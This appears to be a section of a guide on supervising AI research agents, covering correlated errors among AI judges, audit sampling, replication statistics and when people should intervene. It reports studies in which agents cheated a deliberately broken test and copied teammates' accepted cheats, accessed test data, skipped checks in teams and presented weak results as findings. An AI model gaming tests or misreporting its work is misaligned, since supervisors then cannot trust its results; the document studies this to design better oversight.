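Adding more auditors compensates well for one auditor's misses only if they miss different errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had given.

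The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If the judges err independently, φ is 0 and the panel is worth k votes. If they always err on the same items, φ is 1 and it is worth one vote. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. With the same φ, even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

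The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

The figure of two votes may not apply to audits of experiments. The models were older than today's, and people often disagree about such sentence pairs, so an "error" can mean siding with the minority. However, Kohli found that the difficulty of the items explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. The paper's figures for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8 votes across the three datasets, so people's errors also overlap, but less.

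*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern among judges that chose between pairs of answers. Ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same model with different seeds, and averaged 0.24 between different models. Choosing a different model therefore reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them.

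The same measure shows how much a second auditor adds. Suppose two auditors each miss 30% of the errors in agents' reports. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the errors. If their misses had a correlation of φ, both would miss 0.09 + 0.21φ, which is 14% at a correlation of 0.24 and 17% at 0.39. At those correlations, the second auditor would catch about half of the errors the first one missed, compared with 70% if their misses were independent.

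The evidence is less clear on whether the second model should come from a different company. On Dong's scientific code, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written the programs, caught far fewer of the faults than GPT-5.6-Terra, with recall 46.9 points lower under either task description. But the two models differ in ability and ran with different sampling settings, so the gap doesn't show that a model overlooks its own company's mistakes. On the data tables, Haiku flagged 67 of 140 sound items, often because it had miscounted rows or columns. A capable auditor from the same company may well be better than a weak one from another.

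Giving agents separate roles doesn't guarantee that they will make different assumptions either. Torres describes a team in a protein design competition that had different agents coordinate, carry out and review the work. The reviewer helped but missed some mistakes because the agents shared assumptions. Maier likewise reports shared blind spots in the society of 936 agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models.

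A program and a model can overlap much less in the errors they miss than two models do. In Dong's data test, the rule-based program caught 66% of the faulty tables and the auditor caught 46%. Together they caught 112 of the 140, close to the 114 or so expected if their misses were independent. The exact figure depends on the mix of planted faults. A supervisor can measure the overlap in her own work by planting 40 errors in finished reports and counting how many each check misses and how many get past both. If two auditors miss nearly the same errors, she will probably gain more by replacing one of them with a script than by adding a third.

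## Deciding how much checking a result needs

A supervisor who ran every check on every result would spend more on checking than on research. How much a result deserves depends mainly on what she or her agents will do with it next. A check is worth its cost if

p × r × L > c,

where p is the probability that the result contains a serious error, r is the check's recall, L is the loss if the error goes unnoticed, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a person needs two hours at $100 an hour to examine a result, one result in five has a serious error, and the person would catch 70% of those errors. The check then pays for itself once about $1,430 of later work depends on the result. That is about five experiments at $282, the average cost of an Opus 5.5 attempt in TasteVal.

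A fruitless exploratory run falls well below that threshold, and a month of training is far above it. The formula leaves out losses from false alarms, and some other losses, such as those from wrongly claiming that a model is safe, are hard to quantify. But it shows why the loss from an error depends on how soon someone finds it. For example, agents in the nanoGPT speedrun built on nearly all of their claimed improvements, although most were false.

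### Four levels of checking

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* distinguishes mechanical checks, judgement by agents and judgement by people. It argues that each field should state which of these it requires for each kind of result, but doesn't prescribe the answer. For machine-learning experiments, a supervisor could use four levels, each of which adds to the one before:

| What depends on the result | Automatic checks | Work for an auditor | Work for a person |
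|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (an exploratory run) | Ledger entry; initial loss and one-batch test; score from a program the agent can't edit | A random sample of runs | A smaller random sample |
| The next experiment | The other tests for silent bugs; new seeds for both methods; each number traced to its run | Narrow questions about the data split, the baseline and the code | Reads the comparison and decides whether to continue |
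| A main training run | Re-execution on a clean machine; one planned test on untouched data | Replication with independently written code, by another model family | Investigates the warnings, and decides whether the experiment answers the question |
| A published or safety-relevant claim | Tables rebuilt from the result files | A second replication on new data; a serious attempt to refute the claim | A subject expert reads the key code, and someone outside the project approves the claim |

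Most of the automatic checks at the first level take seconds, so the harness can run them on everything. It should also stop the work when a check fails. In the AutoResearchClaw case where eight methods all showed zero bias, a program had flagged the identical results and the lack of variation, but the system wrote the paper anyway.

A result may also be reused later for a purpose that requires more checking. For example, an agent may use last month's exploratory score as a baseline when nobody remembers that it came from one seed. The harness can prevent this by recording the level of checking each result has passed and blocking any large training run that relies on a result that has passed only the first level.

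In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that a result is incomplete without the best attempt to refute it, because agents have made such attempts as easy as analyses that support the claim. They gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no link. Both agents used defensible methods, and the first got a p-value of 0.0006 while the second got 0.855.

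They also warn that more analysis of the same data can't replace an experiment that distinguishes between the competing explanations. For the blur experiment, a second agent could blur photographs at random throughout training to test whether seeing shapes first explains the result.

### How much a re-run should raise confidence

John Ioannidis's 2005 essay *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* explains that the probability that a finding is true depends on how likely it was before the study, the study's power, and the threshold for significance. Suppose agents claim 100 gains, of which 20 are real. A re-run with 80% power confirms 16 of the real gains and, with a 5% false-positive rate, 4 of the 80 false ones. Since 16 of the 20 confirmed gains are real, a successful re-run raises the probability that a gain is real from 20% to 80%. A second, independent re-run would confirm an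 average of 12.8 of the 16 real gains and 0.2 of the 4 false ones, raising the probability to about 98%.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, give the general formula. If at least r of n independent studies succeed, the probability that the finding is true is

R·B(1 − β, r, n) / ( R·B(1 − β, r, n) + B(α, r, n) ).

R is the odds, before the studies, that the finding is true (here 20 to 80, or 0.25), 1 − β is the power and α is the false-positive rate. B(p, r, n) is the chance of at least r successes in n attempts that each succeed with probability p.

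The formula shows why the supervisor needs to know about failed re-runs. The probability that the result is true is 80% after one success in one attempt, but only 38% if all she knows is that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Low-power re-runs also add little. With 20% power, two successes in two attempts give 80%, the same as a single success with 80% power.

Moonesinghe and colleagues caution that their calculation leaves out bias. A leak is a bias that every re-run of the same code repeats. Suppose that 20 of the 80 false gains come from leaks that always produce the gain again, and the other 60 from chance:

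| Stage | Real gains left | False gains from leaks | False gains from chance | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any re-run | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20% |
| After one re-run of the same code | 16 | 20 | 3 | 41% |
| After two re-runs of the same code | 12.8 | 20 | 0.15 | 39% |
| After one re-run and one replication without the leak | 12.8 | 1 | 0.15 | 92% |

The second re-run slightly lowers the share of surviving gains that are real, because it eliminates some real gains and none of the leaks. A supervisor who treated the two re-runs as independent would put the probability that the gain is real at 98%, when the right figure was 39%. A single replication without the leak, and no re-runs, would have given 80%. For a result that changes a main training run, she should therefore ask for new code and a fresh split of the data before she asks for more repetitions.

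The 20% starting figure is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If half of the claimed gains were real, one clean re-run would raise the probability that a given gain is real to 94%. A supervisor can estimate her own starting figure from the share of past claims that held up in an independent replication.

### Spot audits

Most exploratory results will never be replicated, but a supervisor can estimate how many contain errors by checking a random sample. If 5% of all results contained an error, the chance of finding none in 60 randomly chosen results would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So if she finds no errors in 60 results, she can say with about 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free results approximates this upper limit, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 results with no errors. If she finds one error among the 60, the limit rises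 to 7.7%.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use the same arithmetic to calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. If a quarter of the work would fail, nine audits find a failure 90% of the time. If 5% would fail, a 90% chance takes 45 audits and a 99% chance takes 90. Small samples can therefore reveal a process that fails often, but they easily miss occasional errors. To catch those, Bodkin and colleagues recommend also auditing work that shows signs of risk, such as little human review. The supervisor should leave these extra audits out of her estimate of the error rate, because they would make it too high.

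The 5% limit is too optimistic in some common situations:

- The check misses errors. If it catches only half of them, 60 clean results limit the true rate to about 10%.
- The sample mixes different kinds of work. If only ten of the 60 results came from language-model experiments, the error rate for those could still be as high as 26%.
- The results share code. Sixty results from one scoring script tell her little about the next script.
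- The agent knows which results she will examine. The harness should draw the sample after the reports are final.

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing people's understanding as well as the work. An independent auditor would pick an experiment, and the people responsible would have to explain it in a meeting without using AI to produce the answers. If they couldn't, any release that depends on the work would have to wait until they could. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

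The full procedure is meant for large laboratories, but a supervisor can borrow the main idea. She can approve a larger training run only if she can explain to a colleague, without opening the report, how the agent tuned the baseline, which data nobody had touched, and what result would have counted as failure.

### When a good record justifies less checking

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* proposes moving work from human to agent judgement when audits show that agents judge no worse than people, and returning it to people when a later audit shows otherwise. A supervisor might check one in five exploratory results of the same kind until she has 60 clean ones, then one in twenty. After a serious error, she would go back to one in five. She should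 always keep checking some results, because otherwise she wouldn't learn that the error rate had risen.

The AI's track record has to come from audits rather than approvals. AutoResearchClaw has a feature that pauses for review more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled it, and less often where she usually approves. This saves her effort if she reads the work carefully, but if she approves it unread, the system will pause less often at the stages she hasn't checked.

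An agent's good record applies only to the model, tools and type of task that produced it. A new model can be worse in some respects. *Into the Unknown* found, for example, that Claude Opus 5 met fewer integrity criteria than the older Opus 4.8. A new tool can change the scores even if the agent behaves the same, and a new type of task brings errors that earlier audits could not have found. The supervisor should return to the higher sampling rate after any of these changes. To detect a serious decline in a new model sooner, she can keep 20 old tasks with known answers and give them to each new model. She still needs new audits, because 20 clean results are consistent with an error rate as high as about 14%.

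### When a person should step in

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements. The agent may pause for approval before each consequential action, a person may review the work afterwards, or the agent may run freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible step, makes it stop and ask. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when requests come too often or under time pressure. Requiring approval for everything may therefore not be the safest arrangement.

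Liu and colleagues compared seven arrangements for AutoResearchClaw, which divides a project into 23 stages. They ran ten topics under each arrangement and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. In the last column, which is calculated from their acceptance rates, topics that produced no valid paper count as failures.

| When a person steps in | Stages | Mean score of valid papers | Accepted papers from ten topics |
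|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Literature, hypothesis and design only | 3 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Analysis, draft and final check only | 3 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Literature, design and final check | 3 | 5.03 | 5 |
| All six points above | 6 | 7.27 | 7 |
| The boundaries between phases | 8 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 5.19 | 5 |

Early and late guidance fixed different problems. On one topic, early guidance cut a plan from 240 combinations of conditions to a feasible 60. Late guidance limited the claims to what the measurements supported, but it couldn't supply evidence the experiment hadn't produced, and four of the ten topics given late guidance had no valid paper.

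The comparison between six points and all 23 stages is less convincing, because with so few papers, chance could explain the difference between seven and five. The interventions were also prepared texts, so the experiment can't show whether frequent requests make reviewers tired or careless. It does suggest that adding approvals at routine stages brings little benefit.

Leaving all checking until the end is also risky, because even successful agents often need help along the way, as OpenAI's intervention figures showed. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) recommends letting the agent run experiments without waiting, in stages from quick sanity checks to full benchmarks, while a person periodically reviews the report and adjusts the plan.

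Queen and colleagues let scientists step in between rounds of research to choose the next hypothesis. The system's checkpoints limit the damage from errors that people find late. When an auditor discovered that an agent had accessed test data while developing a model, the researchers identified the round when this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, blocked that access and repeated only the affected work.

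For most intern-level projects, a person should probably review the project when the brief is ready, after the first complete comparison with the baseline, and before anyone builds on the result. Between those points, the harness can alert her if a check fails, if the agent asks to change the metric or the data, or if the agent has used half its budget without a working baseline.

### When agents work in teams

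A supervisor may delegate a project to a team of agents that share files and build on one another's results. Even if one agent behaves carefully, the team may not, and one agent's shortcut can spread.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing special code to pass the test and allowed the agent to stop and explain the problem. In most experiments the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

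Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record, which showed a program that passed, still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 82% of agents cheated if the record already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

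Cheating could also carry over to new work. When agents got a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheat spread widely on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

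These rates come from one kind of task with a deliberately broken test, and they differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a research project's shared list of best scores is structured much like Vaid's record. If one agent tunes its classifier on leaked photographs and the list shows it in first place, the other agents see both the method and a sign that it is allowed. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The supervisor can also give the next task to a fresh agent and remove rejected code from the shared folder, although Vaid didn't test whether removal helps.

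*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible with the data supplied, so the agents had to choose between them. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.

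Judging from the transcripts, agents in teams seem to have left problems to one another, a pattern called diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across five Claude models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than the team's. When the researchers adjusted statistically for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points. They did not experiment on the behaviours themselves, and the adjustment explained much less of the difference on a second task, a news recommender.

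Mutual review and a group chat didn't reliably help. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32 points. A research team could likewise require one agent to run the whole pipeline on data with known answers, let it fix any part of the pipeline, and give it the brief as its specification.

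Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. A team's record on one task was a poor guide to its record on another. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news recommender. A supervisor who switches from one agent to a team should therefore start a new record, even if the model stays the same.

### How much of the judging agents can take over

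*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* makes a strong case that agents will soon do most of the verification. It describes agents that produced material for 45 papers and eight experimental programmes within weeks. One person spending three working days on each would need more than seven months to check them all. Requiring human review of everything would either halt the work or lead people to sign off on material they hadn't read.

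Human review is also a weak standard, as the trials with planted errors showed. Agents can rerun calculations that human reviewers almost never rerun, and an agent's error rate can be measured directly, whereas people usually trust a human reviewer on reputation. The rapid rise in recall on CRED also supports this position. In the agents' own work, agents found every error known so far before a person had looked, but nobody independently reviewed the same material to see what the agents had missed.

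One reason to keep an expert is that other checks can miss errors of judgement. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) argues that current systems are unreliable at deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing or an experiment is sufficient. A program can compare a number with a log, and an auditor can compare code with a brief, but neither comparison shows whether the brief asked for the right experiment. The AutoResearchClaw paper with eight zero biases passed its number check, and agents in the shadow evaluations presented underpowered tests as findings. To recognise such failures, a reviewer has to know what a convincing answer would look like, which often nobody has written down.

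Both positions are partly right, because they concern different questions. Checking that a run happened as reported is already mostly a job for programs, and auditors are getting better at finding known threats to an experiment's validity. There is much less evidence that auditors can judge whether an experiment answers its question, since most benchmarks for them use errors that someone could define in advance. For now, an expert should make that judgement for any result that changes a main training run or supports a public claim.

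A supervisor can measure when her field needs less checking by an expert. For each result in a random sample, the expert and the auditor separately write down whether the experiment answers its question and what evidence is missing. They then compare answers and, where possible, settle disagreements with a further experiment. If the auditor is right at least as often as the expert, the expert can check a smaller sample.
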